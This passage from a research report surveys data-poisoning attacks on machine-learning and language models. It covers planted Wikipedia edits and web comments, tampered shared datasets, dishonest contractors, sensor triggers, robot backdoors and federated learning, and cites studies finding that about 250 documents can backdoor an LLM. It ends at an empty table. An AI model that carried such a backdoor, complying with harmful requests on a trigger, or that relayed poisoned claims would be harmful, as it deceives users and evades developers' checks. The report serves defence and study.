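The exact time of each copy was unknown, so the estimate used the earliest possible time to decide whether an edit was too late, and the latest possible time to decide whether editors could have undone it. With the best choice of timing, 6.5% of edits would have ended up in the snapshot. These cautious assumptions help explain why the figure is so much lower than 32%.

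Carlini and colleagues calculated the 6.5% figure from past records and made no edits themselves. They assumed one attempt on every article, but Wikipedia would block an account or IP address long before it had edited millions of pages. However, someone interested in only a few articles could repeat an edit after editors undid it. Carlini and colleagues also chose the best timing with hindsight, though they think an attacker could get close to it by studying more snapshots.

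They repeated the calculation for 35 other languages and got results between 0.95% and 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Small Wikipedias take less time to snapshot, which makes it easier to predict when each article will be captured. Developers of multilingual models also tend to rely more on Wikipedia for these languages, because they have less other text to use.

How much this matters depends on the model. Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model from Google, but only 0.04% of the training tokens in Dolma 3. Still, 6.5% of the 6.67 million encyclopedia pages in Dolma 3's pool would be about 430,000 documents. A larger obstacle is that the attacker has to get an edit into the particular snapshot a developer will use. The encyclopedia text in Dolma 3 comes from Ai2's earlier corpus, so an edit made while Ai2 was assembling Dolma 3 would have come too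 late.

Carlini and colleagues told Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, about the problem, and Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged it before the paper came out. The percentages are based on the 2022 snapshot schedule and would change if the schedule or the order of copying changed.

### Comments on other people's pages

Buying a domain gives an attacker control of specific addresses on a list. Someone who comments under a page about bicycle brakes has no such certainty, because the comment has to get through a crawl and a long series of filters. Graf and colleagues developed a method called HALFLIFE to estimate the chance that it will, which is the inclusion probability:

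P(included) = P(page accepts content) × P(content survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

Graf and colleagues sampled 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl archive from the end of 2025 and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced real comments in the archived pages with short questions and answers and ran the pages through Dolma 3's text extraction and filters. The table shows what would happen to one million crawled pages if an attacker tried to comment on all of them. Each probability applies only to pages that passed the previous step.

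| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| The page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| The page passes the quality filter for its topic | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The three filters together keep 5.5% of pages, so the inclusion probability is 3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5%, or about 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but the figures for the individual steps don't support this.

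Whether a planted comment passes the filters depends much more on the page than on the comment. The filters score whole documents, and a comment of about 37 words hardly changes the score of a long article. When Graf and colleagues left the original comments in place, 7.2% of pages passed, not much more than with the planted ones. An attacker's comment is therefore roughly as likely to pass as anyone else's on the same page.

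Graf and colleagues make a misleading comparison when they point out that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3 (0.067%). Wikipedia's figure is a share of the finished pool, while 0.13% is a share of the pages that entered the pipeline, most of which never reach the pool. An attacker who commented on every possible page would account for more than 0.13% of the finished pool. But in a crawl the size of the one from August 2026, that would mean commenting on about 73 million pages.

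The number of attempts an attack would take is a more useful measure. Graf and colleagues cite a finding by Souly and colleagues that 250 poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor. With an inclusion probability of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 186,000 randomly chosen pages to get 250 documents into the corpus. That number overstates the difficulty, because most of those pages have no comments and the attacker would have to post on only about 6,300 of them.

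However, in a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429 (23%) let people post without an account. (This count must cover a different set of pages, since it is larger than the whole sample behind the 3.4%.) If the same proportion applied to the sample, the inclusion probability for someone who never creates an account would be about 0.03%. Accounts are often free, so the figure for a persistent attacker is probably between 0.03% and 0.13% before allowing for moderators and spam filters.

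The estimate also assumes that the comment is on the page when the crawler arrives. The site owner may delete it first, or the crawler may not come back. The inclusion probability doesn't measure how many times the comment will appear in training. Dolma 3's mixing step includes the best pages on a topic up to seven times, so a comment under an excellent article about brakes could appear more times than several comments under mediocre ones combined.

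### Why advertisements don't get through

Anyone with a modest budget can also buy space on other people's pages through advertising networks, which place ads without asking the site owner about each one. Graf and colleagues tested this route too and found that it doesn't work. In 330,567 archived pages with slots for more than a million ads, about 93% of the slots were empty. Nearly all the rest were impossible to classify, a few held image banners, and none contained a text ad.

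The slots are empty because an advertising network chooses the ad only when a visitor opens the page. The page contains a program that starts an auction among advertisers and displays the winner's ad. Common Crawl saves the page without running such programs, so the auction never happens.

Some crawlers do run them, so Graf and colleagues revisited 10,000 of the pages with software that behaves like a full browser. Most of the ad slots now filled, but about three quarters of them displayed the ad in a separate frame from another site. Browsers keep these frames apart from the surrounding page for security reasons, so the ad's words never became part of the page's text. Just under 6% of the slots did add text to the page, but none of it came from advertisers. Two thirds of this text was links that Google had generated to fill unsold space, and the rest was stray program code.

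The study left out sponsored articles and other ads that a site owner approves individually. Some of these are ordinary text and may well survive extraction, but an attacker would have to persuade each site's owner to accept them.

### What survives rewriting

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them, so planted text must also survive the rewriting. Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of poison in pages that had already passed the filters. They then split each page into paragraphs of at most 225 words and had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase each one separately in the style of Wikipedia.

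| What they planted | Pages | Still present after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish as the answer to a question | 257 | 1.2% |
| A question repeated word for word as its own answer | 310 | 1.0% |
| A trigger followed by a harmful answer | 300 | 6.7% (the trigger) |
| A claim that one company or product is better than its rival | 300 | 65.3% |

When a model paraphrases a text, it keeps the meaning and changes the wording. It drops gibberish, which has no meaning, and the rewording removes exact repetition. But a claim that one brand of car is better than another is part of the text's meaning, so a faithful paraphrase will usually include it.

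The harmful answers show the same pattern. Their content survived in 70% of pages, but the trigger survived in only 6.7%. A model trained on the rewritten pages might still learn something harmful from the answers, but to learn the backdoor it would need to see them together with the trigger, which would rarely happen.

These rates come from one rewriting model with one set of instructions, and another language model judged whether the claims were still there. A developer who asked for corrections as well as paraphrases might remove more false claims. Rewriting protects a model only if the developer leaves the originals out of its training data. Maini and colleagues, who introduced the technique that Graf and colleagues copied, trained their models on both the originals and the rewrites.

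### Other pipelines and real crawls

Graf and colleagues used Dolma 3's pipeline for all their estimates, and a different pipeline could keep quite different pages. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) ran the same filters on text from three text extraction programs and found that 61% of the pages that passed did so with only one of them. The share of comments that survive could vary even more. The documentation for Trafilatura, the program used to build FineWeb, lists comments separately from a page's main text. If a developer extracted only the main text, a comment's chance of surviving would fall from 71.9% to nearly zero.

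The planted comments were also simulations, but there is some evidence from pages that people actually put online to waste crawlers' time or spoil training data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) tracked the output of several tools that produce such content. One of them, Nepenthes, is a tarpit, a program that serves crawlers an endless maze of linked pages. It fills the pages with text that sounds normal for a few words at a time but makes no sense overall. Another, Poison Fountain, supplies fluent text and code with deliberate errors.

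Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 different documents from three sites that ran tools of this kind. It stored no such output from five others, in one case because the site blocked AI crawlers and in another because the site displayed its text only in a browser. Zhang and colleagues ran the material they had gathered through their own reconstructions of three well-known pipelines.

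| Type of page | Passes FineWeb | Passes C4 | Passes DCLM-Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nepenthes pages from Common Crawl | 3.0% | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Random pages from Common Crawl | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

The results for Poison Fountain differ by a factor of about 500 between pipelines, so an inclusion probability for Dolma 3 can't be assumed to hold for another corpus. The errors in Poison Fountain's text also didn't seem to affect whether the pipelines removed it. Most of the text resembles technical documentation, and the filters that removed it removed genuine documentation at least as often. The rates for random pages were low partly because only 28% of them were in English.

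Zhang and colleagues checked a sample of Poison Fountain's code by hand and found errors in about two thirds of the files. When they applied the filters used for StarCoder2, a family of models that write code, the filters kept 93.6% of the Poison Fountain files and 95.0% of ordinary files from GitHub. These rates cover only the filtering step, since someone would first have to upload the bad code to GitHub for it to reach such a corpus.

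Zhang and colleagues also tested poison from three published attacks that other researchers had already shown to affect models. In every pipeline, the poisoned examples passed at a rate within 6.4 percentage points of the rate for the same examples without the poison. This agrees with what Graf and colleagues found for comments. Filters designed to remove badly written or badly formatted text can't be expected to remove poison that has neither flaw.

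At least one planted page has reached a released corpus. In 2025, Common Crawl captured 53 pages of the Nepenthes maze early enough for them to reach FineWeb. Zhang and colleagues searched the parts of FineWeb built from two of the crawls, which had captured 36 of these pages, and found one. Its timestamp matched Common Crawl's record to the second. The survival rate of 3.0% estimated with the reconstructed pipeline implies about 1.1 pages, which is close to the result, but one page is too few to confirm the rate. The page found was also a whole page on a site that the tool's developer controlled, not a comment on someone else's site.

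All of this evidence depends on Common Crawl, because commercial laboratories don't publish what their own crawlers collect. Their crawlers may visit different sites, return more often or skip comments. Crawlers that run a page's scripts would also capture comments that appear only in a browser, which Common Crawl misses. The inclusion probability for the strongest commercial models could be higher or lower than 0.13%, and outsiders can't currently measure it.

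## Poisoning through databases, APIs, contractors and sensors

Data that a developer buys, downloads or receives as a feed does not go through most of the steps that keep planted comments out of a web corpus. Far fewer people can write to it, but most of what they write reaches the model unless a reviewer rejects it. These datasets are also much smaller than a web corpus, so each entry has more influence on the model.

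Accidental errors can also do more damage in data from a database or sensor than in web text, because the same mistake can be repeated in every record. The mistakes of millions of web authors partly cancel out.

### Shared datasets

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets, hosts over 100,000 public datasets according to *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*. Anyone with an account can publish one and change it later. The platform keeps old versions and gives each an identifier computed from its contents. A developer who requests a dataset by name alone gets the latest version, but can also specify an identifier to get the same files every time. Specifying the identifier protects against later changes, but not against errors or poison already in that version.

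Suppose a dataset of bicycle parts lists bolt torques in inch-pounds, and someone repackages it with the column labelled as newton metres. A newton metre is about nine inch-pounds, so a model trained on the copy would output torques for brake bolts that are about nine times too high. More rows wouldn't help, because every row has the same error.

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) points out that standard safeguards don't cover insiders, or people who fake credentials or trusted names to modify existing datasets. It cites one real-world attack, in which someone added hateful speech to a dataset of IMDB film reviews.

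Faking a trusted name seems to be easy. In 2023, a security researcher created Hugging Face accounts in the names of real organisations, according to ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the US non-profit MITRE. Employees of those organisations asked to join, and the researcher gained full access to any models they uploaded, including the ability to replace them. The same trick could give an attacker access to datasets. In another ATLAS case, a researcher found that anyone could register for the private code repository of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. The repository held keys to a store of 70,000 video samples. Outsiders could have tampered with a company's files in both cases, but neither case shows that anyone poisoned a model this way.

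An attacker can also publish an altered copy of a dataset and hope that people choose it over the original. Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *Distributed Denial of Science*, tested this on AI agents that do research and run on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They altered datasets on five topics, such as hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars, and wrote misleading descriptions for them. They then put the copies in private repositories that looked public to the agents.

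The agents retrieved an altered dataset in 84% of 450 runs. The final report presented the false findings without caveat in 50% of runs, and the agents noticed the manipulation in only 6%. An audit that compared each dataset with related ones, looked for papers citing it and checked for statistical anomalies reduced the share of fully misled reports to zero. The agents still used altered data in 40% of the audited runs.

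This experiment tested retrieval, so no model was trained on the altered data. But a developer who lets an agent gather training data would face the same problem. The most useful warning signs were disagreement with other datasets and simple anomalies such as impossible values. A developer could also check for both before training.

Malware scanning is a weaker safeguard because it can detect code that would attack the developer's computer, but not false labels in a dataset. VirusTotal (2025), a service that checks suspicious files with many antivirus programs, announced that its results would appear next to files on Hugging Face, including datasets.

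### Services that learn from their users

Email users help train spam filters by marking messages as spam or not spam. Their reports contain many honest mistakes, because people often mark a newsletter as spam when they have lost interest in it. A filter that gives these reports too much weight will hide the newsletter from people who still want it.

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls 1% of the training messages can make the spam filter SpamBayes useless. They also developed attacks that stop a victim from receiving particular emails.

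Spammers have tried to poison Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as not spam. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. He led Google's anti-abuse research at the time, so this is good evidence that the attempts happened, but he doesn't report whether any of them changed what the filter let through.

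Bursztein recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute. If a filter learned from 10 million reports and accepted at most 10 from each account, an attacker would need 10,000 accounts to supply 1% of them. Attackers can buy accounts on black markets, so a limit makes the attack more expensive but doesn't prevent it. He also suggests running the new and old filters on the same emails, and not releasing the new one if it fails on a fixed set of known examples.

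Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from conversations on Twitter, had much less protection. According to MITRE, a group of users coordinated to send it abusive messages, and it began to send similar abuse to other people. Microsoft shut it down within 24 hours. The users also exploited a command that made Tay repeat whatever they wrote, so some of its output was copied rather than learned.

Antivirus developers and researchers often train malware detectors on files that people upload to services such as VirusTotal. MITRE's catalogue describes a case from around 2020 in which the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Someone had uploaded many samples in a short time, all with the same compile time and with code that was 74% to 98% similar. The samples were automatically generated variants of one file. Some of them didn't run but still received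 the ransomware label.

A detector trained on these files could learn to recognise quirks of the program that generated them rather than features of ransomware. Near-copies can also end up in both the training and test sets, which makes a detector look better than it is. MITRE lists the case as poisoning by an unknown attacker, but doesn't identify any detector that trained on the files or explain what the uploader wanted. The case is therefore stronger evidence that someone contaminated a shared source than that someone attacked a model.

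A feed can also go wrong without an attacker. If a weather service starts sending 0 instead of a blank for missing temperatures, a model that predicts bicycle rentals may learn that many people rent bicycles on freezing days. A developer who saves every response with its date can at least find out when the problem began.

Chatbots that learn from user ratings create a similar opening. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) studied how users could exploit these ratings to add false knowledge to a model that everyone uses. Its experiments used datasets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples and mostly poisoned 10% to 40% of them. To poison 10% of 5,000 ratings, an attacker would have to supply 500, which one persistent person could manage, but the same share of a million ratings would be 100,000. The results therefore apply best to small or narrowly selected feedback datasets.

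### Contractors and data vendors

Fine-tuning datasets are small enough for a single contributor to matter. Dolly-15K, one of the datasets used in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026), has about 15,000 human-written instruction-response pairs. Someone who wrote 150 of them would control 1% of the dataset, but would have to write about 100 million documents to control 1% of Dolma 3's pool.

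Contractors' honest mistakes matter more for the same reason. If the guidelines for a task are unclear, a whole team may misread them in the same way, and the model will learn the misreading. Adding raters reduces random errors but doesn't fix a shared misreading. For example, if three raters independently choose the better of two answers and each is wrong 10% of the time, the majority choice is wrong only 2.8% of the time.

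This accuracy requires three ratings per pair instead of one. Under the label-flip lemma, 10% wrong labels reduce a dataset's effective size to 64% of its actual size, and 2.8% reduce it to about 89%. With a budget of 300,000 ratings, a developer could label 300,000 pairs once, equivalent to 192,000 clean pairs, or label 100,000 pairs three times, equivalent to about 89,000. A developer who worries only about random errors may therefore prefer single ratings, as long as there are enough pairs to label.

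Multiple ratings help more when one rater is dishonest. A dishonest rater who works alone can make every label wrong. If two honest raters label the same items, the dishonest rater succeeds only when at least one of them makes a mistake, which happens 19% of the time if the raters don't collude.

Many developers get this work from specialist vendors, so a break-in at one company can affect several of them. Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data for customers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In April 2026, it confirmed a security breach linked to LiteLLM, a widely used program for connecting software to AI services. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that hackers had planted code in LiteLLM to collect login details. This was malicious software rather than poisoned training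 data, although some coverage calls the program "poisoned".

The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data from Mercor. The samples it published appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Reports that the breach had also compromised customers' datasets and secret projects were unconfirmed. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). *USA: AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors' data handling* (Bindley, 2026) reported at least seven class-action lawsuits, and allegations that the breach had exposed recorded job interviews, facial biometrics and screenshots of contractors' computers.

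These reports describe stolen data, not altered data. To poison a dataset, an intruder needs permission to change files, not just read them. A stolen login can give both permissions, so a vendor that has lost login details has reason to compare its datasets with copies from before the breach.

### Faulty sensors and planted patterns

Developers of cars, robots, factory equipment and medical devices train models on sensor recordings. The table gives hypothetical examples of how these recordings can mislead a model.

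| Problem | Example | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | A factory's pressure gauge reads slightly higher every month | It learns a normal range that is out of date |
| Miscalibration | A car's camera points one degree to the left of where the software assumes | It misplaces everything the camera sees, by about 0.9 metres at a distance of 50 metres |
| Missing conditions | A set of heart recordings includes no children | It does well on adults in tests but may fail on children |
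| Planted pattern | Someone adds a mark to a few stop signs and labels them as speed limits | It works normally until it sees the mark |

A second sensor can reveal drift and miscalibration, and a list of the conditions the recordings should cover can reveal gaps. These checks may miss a planted pattern, because a camera that records a marked sign is working correctly and the fault is in the link between the mark and the label.

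*FIGhost* (2025) tested such a backdoor on real traffic signs, using fluorescent ink as the trigger. The attacker can choose when the pattern becomes visible, and the sign can look ordinary the rest of the time. The attack worked on object detectors and on models that combine images with language, and the defences the researchers tried didn't stop it.

Other poisoned images are easier to detect. *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) trained a detector on 39,209 photographs of traffic signs, half of them poisoned with small changes to the pixels, and tested it on another 12,630. The detector classified 99.97% of the test images correctly when the changes were largest and 99.11% when they were smallest.

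Half the images in this test were poisoned, and a real attacker would probably poison far fewer. Suppose only 1% of the 39,209 images, or 392, were poisoned. If the detector misclassified 0.89% of both clean and poisoned images, it would catch about 389 of the poisoned ones but also flag about 345 clean ones, so nearly half of its warnings would be false. The detector was also trained on the same kind of poison used in the test, so it might do worse against a different attack.

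Poisoned training data can change a robot's whole sequence of movements. Robots increasingly use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models learn from demonstrations, so a clumsy operator can make the robot clumsy. *AttackVLA* (2025) explains that each demonstration contains an instruction, images and a series of actions. An attacker can add a trigger to a few demonstrations and replace the correct actions with different ones.

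In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to make robots disregard their instructions and do a different task when a particular object was in view. For example, a robot told to pick up a bowl would pick up a cup. They poisoned 1% of the demonstrations and compared their method with two earlier attacks, GoBA and BackdoorVLA-VT. The table shows averages over four sets of simulated tasks. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for GoBA.

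| Model | Normal success, clean training | Normal success, earlier attacks | Attack success, earlier attacks | Normal success, new attack | Attack success, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 69.1%, 68.4% | 7.7%, 10.6% | 72.2% | 75.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 81.5%, 81.3% | 17.2%, 16.8% | 93.2% | 79.0% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 89.8%, 85.9% | 13.3%, 17.9% | 91.1% | 78.3% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 89.4%, 90.6% | 13.9%, 16.6% | 93.2% | 80.3% |

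The new attack succeeded far more often, but it requires the attacker to control the fine-tuning procedure as well as supply bad demonstrations. The attacker trains separate parts of the model on clean and poisoned demonstrations so that the clean ones don't weaken the backdoor. In the earlier attacks, the model is trained on all the demonstrations together, so their results are a better guide to what a dishonest data supplier could achieve. Under those conditions, a 1% poisoning rate rarely made a robot complete the attacker's task.

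The earlier attacks also seem to have made the robots worse at normal tasks, which might alert the developer. The exact losses are uncertain because Huang and colleagues took the clean results from other publications, whose test procedures may have differed.

Some triggers don't appear in the images. *State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the starting position of the robot's arm as the trigger. It reports attack success rates above 90% across five models and five real-world tasks, with no loss of normal performance. Checking only the images in the training data would reveal nothing unusual, so reviewers also need to look for starting positions that always come with odd movements.

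### Training across many devices

Some developers never collect the data at all. In federated learning, many devices train a shared model without sending their data to the developer. Google's Gboard keyboard uses it to predict the next word, and Apple's Siri uses it for speech recognition. In each round, a server sends the current model to a random selection of devices. Each device trains the model on its own data and sends back the change in the model's parameters, and the server combines the changes:

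new model = old model + w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … + w_KΔ_K

Here K is the number of devices in the round, Δ₁ is the change from the first device, and w₁ is that device's share of all the data used in the round, so a device with more data has more influence.

This protects privacy but stops the developer from cleaning the data. If a phone's microphone is faulty, the server receives only a strange update. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) notes that an attack meant to make a model generally worse looks the same to a detector as a system failure.

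Many published attacks assume that the attacker controls up to a quarter of the devices. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that for Gboard, with about a billion installations, this would mean 250 million phones. They tested much smaller attacks against a server that simply averages the updates. The compromised devices either trained on mislabeled data or sent false updates directly (model poisoning).

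| Task | Accuracy without an attack | 0.1% of devices use poisoned data | 0.01% of devices send false updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters (FEMNIST) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR10) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records (Purchase) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Poisoned data did little harm, while false updates did more with a tenth as many devices. Even 0.01% of Gboard's devices would be 100,000 phones. A simple cap on the amount of data each device can contribute was highly effective against poisoned data. Another simple defence shrinks any update above a fixed size, and it didn't reduce accuracy on CIFAR10 when there was no attack. With defences of this kind, attacks that used 1% of devices lowered accuracy by less than 1% in most settings. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, which has an interest in the result. The study covers general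 damage rather than backdoors.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, argue that many studies let the attacker's devices take part in every round, although real servers choose devices at random. Suppose a server picks 10 of 100 devices. Chen and colleagues calculate that an attacker would need to control 71 devices to have a 99% chance that at least 4 of the 10 are compromised. The exact number is 69 if the server picks 10 different devices. They also calculate that a particular device has only a 0.001% chance of taking part in five given rounds in a row.

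When Chen and colleagues repeated published attacks under more realistic conditions, the results became unstable and varied more between datasets. Several attacks that had looked strong became less effective or visibly damaged the model's normal performance. An attack may therefore succeed in one round and wear off later, so testing only the final model can miss the earlier success.

Some attacks still work under realistic limits. *BadSampler* (2024) describes one designed to work with the numbers of devices and compromised participants found in real systems. Developers also don't always use the available defences. Of the 14 federated learning platforms that Chen and colleagues reviewed, 11 had no listed defence against poisoning.

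## How much poisoned data it takes

Recent experiments with language models suggest that the number of poisoned documents often matters more than their share of the training data. Researchers usually describe a poisoning attack by the share the attacker controls, such as 1% of a robot's demonstrations or 0.01% of the phones that train a keyboard. If an attack's success depends on that share, a larger corpus is safer because the attacker has to plant more text.

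### Fixed share or fixed number

In 2024, Yiming Zhang and colleagues tested pretraining attacks in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, assuming that the attacker controls 0.1% of the data. For a model like Olmo 3, which trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, that share would be 5.9 billion tokens. Rewriting all of Wikipedia would give an attacker control of less than half that amount.

However, large models also learn more from each example, which could cancel out the dilution. Zhang's team trained models of every size on the same amount of text, so their results can't show how the amount of poison needed changes as the corpus grows.

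Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, which Hoffmann and colleagues had found to be the best use of a given amount of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of text, making eight combinations of model and corpus, with between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens. For each combination, they planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and repeated each run with three random seeds.

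The backdoor made the model write gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text from the Pile, a public training corpus, then the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, says it chose this behaviour partly because researchers can measure it during pretraining. Backdoors that insert flaws into code, for example, are hard to measure reliably until after fine-tuning.

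To test a model, the team had it continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed at every size.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The table compares that total with the 0.1% share that earlier work assumed. The last row is an extrapolation to the size of Olmo 3's training run, which is far larger than any corpus in the experiment.

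| Training tokens | Documents needed for a 0.1% share | Share made up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion (600 million parameters) | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 40 billion (2 billion parameters) | 24,000 | 0.001% |
| 140 billion (7 billion parameters) | 83,000 | 0.0003% |
| 260 billion (13 billion parameters) | 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| 5.9 trillion (not tested) | 3.5 million | 0.000007% |

The 250-document figure isn't an exact threshold, because the team tested only three amounts of poisoned data. Anthropic's charts show that the 2-billion-parameter model began to produce gibberish after training on about 110 poisoned documents, while the smallest model did so after about 190. With 500 documents, the four model sizes behaved almost identically.

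In the main comparison, larger models also had larger corpora, so two opposite effects could have cancelled out. The extra runs help separate them, because the 600-million-parameter model learned the backdoor after a similar number of poisoned documents whether its corpus had 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens, though this is only a fourfold range.

Clean text probably makes so little difference because it doesn't contain the trigger. Training on another billion ordinary pages will change how a model continues ordinary sentences, but it should have little effect on what the model does after a string that appears only in poisoned documents. The experiments don't test this explanation directly.

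### A different behaviour

Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training, so they could resume training a 6.9-billion-parameter model partway through instead of starting from scratch. In each poisoned sample, they inserted the trigger at a random point and replaced the next 300 tokens with a German translation.

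In one set of experiments, training continued from the halfway point for 300 steps, with poison rates from 0.1% to 5%. At every rate, the attack success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had been trained on. The model also stayed in English in nearly all tests without the trigger, including those with a similar-looking phrase.

The model needed somewhat more poisoned samples when they were more concentrated. The team tested this by varying the poisoned share of a batch from 10% to 50%. A model adjusts its parameters once per batch of samples, and the team suggests that it has to make several successive adjustments in response to poison before it learns the behaviour. If so, it would learn less from 100 poisoned samples in one batch than from 10 in each of ten batches. Poisoned web pages would normally end up scattered through a corpus, which favours the attacker.

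In another test, the team trained Pythia on batches of only poisoned samples, starting from checkpoints at about 25%, 50% and 99% of its original training. The attack worked well after about four batches from every checkpoint, so the amount of earlier clean training made little difference. But four batches of 1,024 samples contain about 4,100 poisoned samples, far more than 250. Concentrating the poison in so few batches probably raised the number needed. The result still shows that this number can be nearly constant across corpus sizes but differ between behaviours and training methods.

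### Fine-tuning

The fine-tuning experiments covered a much wider range of dataset sizes. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's assistant model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Each poisoned sample contained a harmful request, the trigger and a harmful answer. The team added an equal number of harmful requests answered with refusals and filled the rest of the dataset with harmless instructions.

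Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples hardly changed the number of poisoned samples needed. The team summarised the results with a fitted formula:

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−(0.86^β))

Here n is the total number of training samples and β is the number of poisoned ones. For a success rate of 50%, the formula gives about 17 poisoned samples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. If the attacker had to poison the same share of both datasets, the larger one would require about 1,700.

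The team also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public API. The switch to German passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned samples at all three dataset sizes (1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 samples). The formula fitted to these runs implies only about 32 to 37, perhaps because its published constants are rounded. Such formulas are therefore only a rough guide, and they also depend on the kinds of equation the fitting software could choose from.

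The learning rate mattered more than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 samples, reducing GPT-3.5 Turbo's learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned samples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. With Llama, poisoned samples at the very end of training were ineffective if the learning rate had been falling throughout, because updates to the model were tiny by then.

One contractor could easily write 90 examples, and the resulting backdoor would be hard to notice. A Llama model trained on 100 poisoned samples out of 1,000 complied with 96% of harmful requests that included the trigger and refused all those without it. It also complied with 7% of requests that included a similar-looking phrase. Its score on ARC's easier science questions fell from 95% to 75%, but the drop came from the fine-tuning rather than the poison, since a model fine-tuned without any poison scored only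 50%. Each score is based on only 100 questions.

### False medical claims

Poisoning can do harm without a trigger if the model repeats a falsehood to anyone who asks. Alber and colleagues studied this kind of attack in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. They planted false medical information in a popular training dataset, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US health agency's summary of the paper. NYU Langone, the New York hospital system where members of the team work, identifies the dataset as the Pile and says an AI system wrote the false text. One example was a fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

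*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful responses to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8% when misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data. It doesn't specify whether the increase is relative or in percentage points. If a clean model gave harmful responses 10% of the time, a poisoned one would give them about 10.5% of the time if the increase is relative, or 14.8% if it is in percentage points.

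The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks. A likely reason is that such tests cover many subjects, while the poison affects only a few. If 5 of the 1,000 questions on a medical exam concern a vaccine that the attacker has lied about, a model that gets all five wrong loses half a percentage point, which could easily be chance. A multiple-choice exam also can't show what advice a model would give when it writes freely. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* cites this kind of result as a reason not to rely mainly on benchmark scores when judging whether a medical model is safe. It recommends testing models with adversarial misinformation and comparing their answers with medical databases.

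Alber and colleagues checked each answer against a database of known relationships between medical concepts. The check caught 91.9% of the harmful content, but about 19% of its warnings were false.

The medical result doesn't settle whether an attacker needs a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of documents. The 0.001% rate is about six times the share that 250 documents made up in the largest corpus used by Souly and colleagues, but the two attacks aren't comparable because the medical one used no trigger. A corpus that contains lies about vaccines also contains accurate pages about them, and a larger corpus will usually contain more of these. The accurate pages may therefore dilute a false claim more than they would dilute a backdoor.

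### Planted preferences

Graf and colleagues planted short questions and answers in training data that favoured one company or product over its rival, without using a trigger. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, then compared each with a clean model of the same size on 20 new pairs of statements. The table lists some of their results for models before post-training, ordered by approximate number of poisoned tokens.

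| Parameters | Training tokens | Poison rate | Poisoned tokens | Shift towards the favoured name (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
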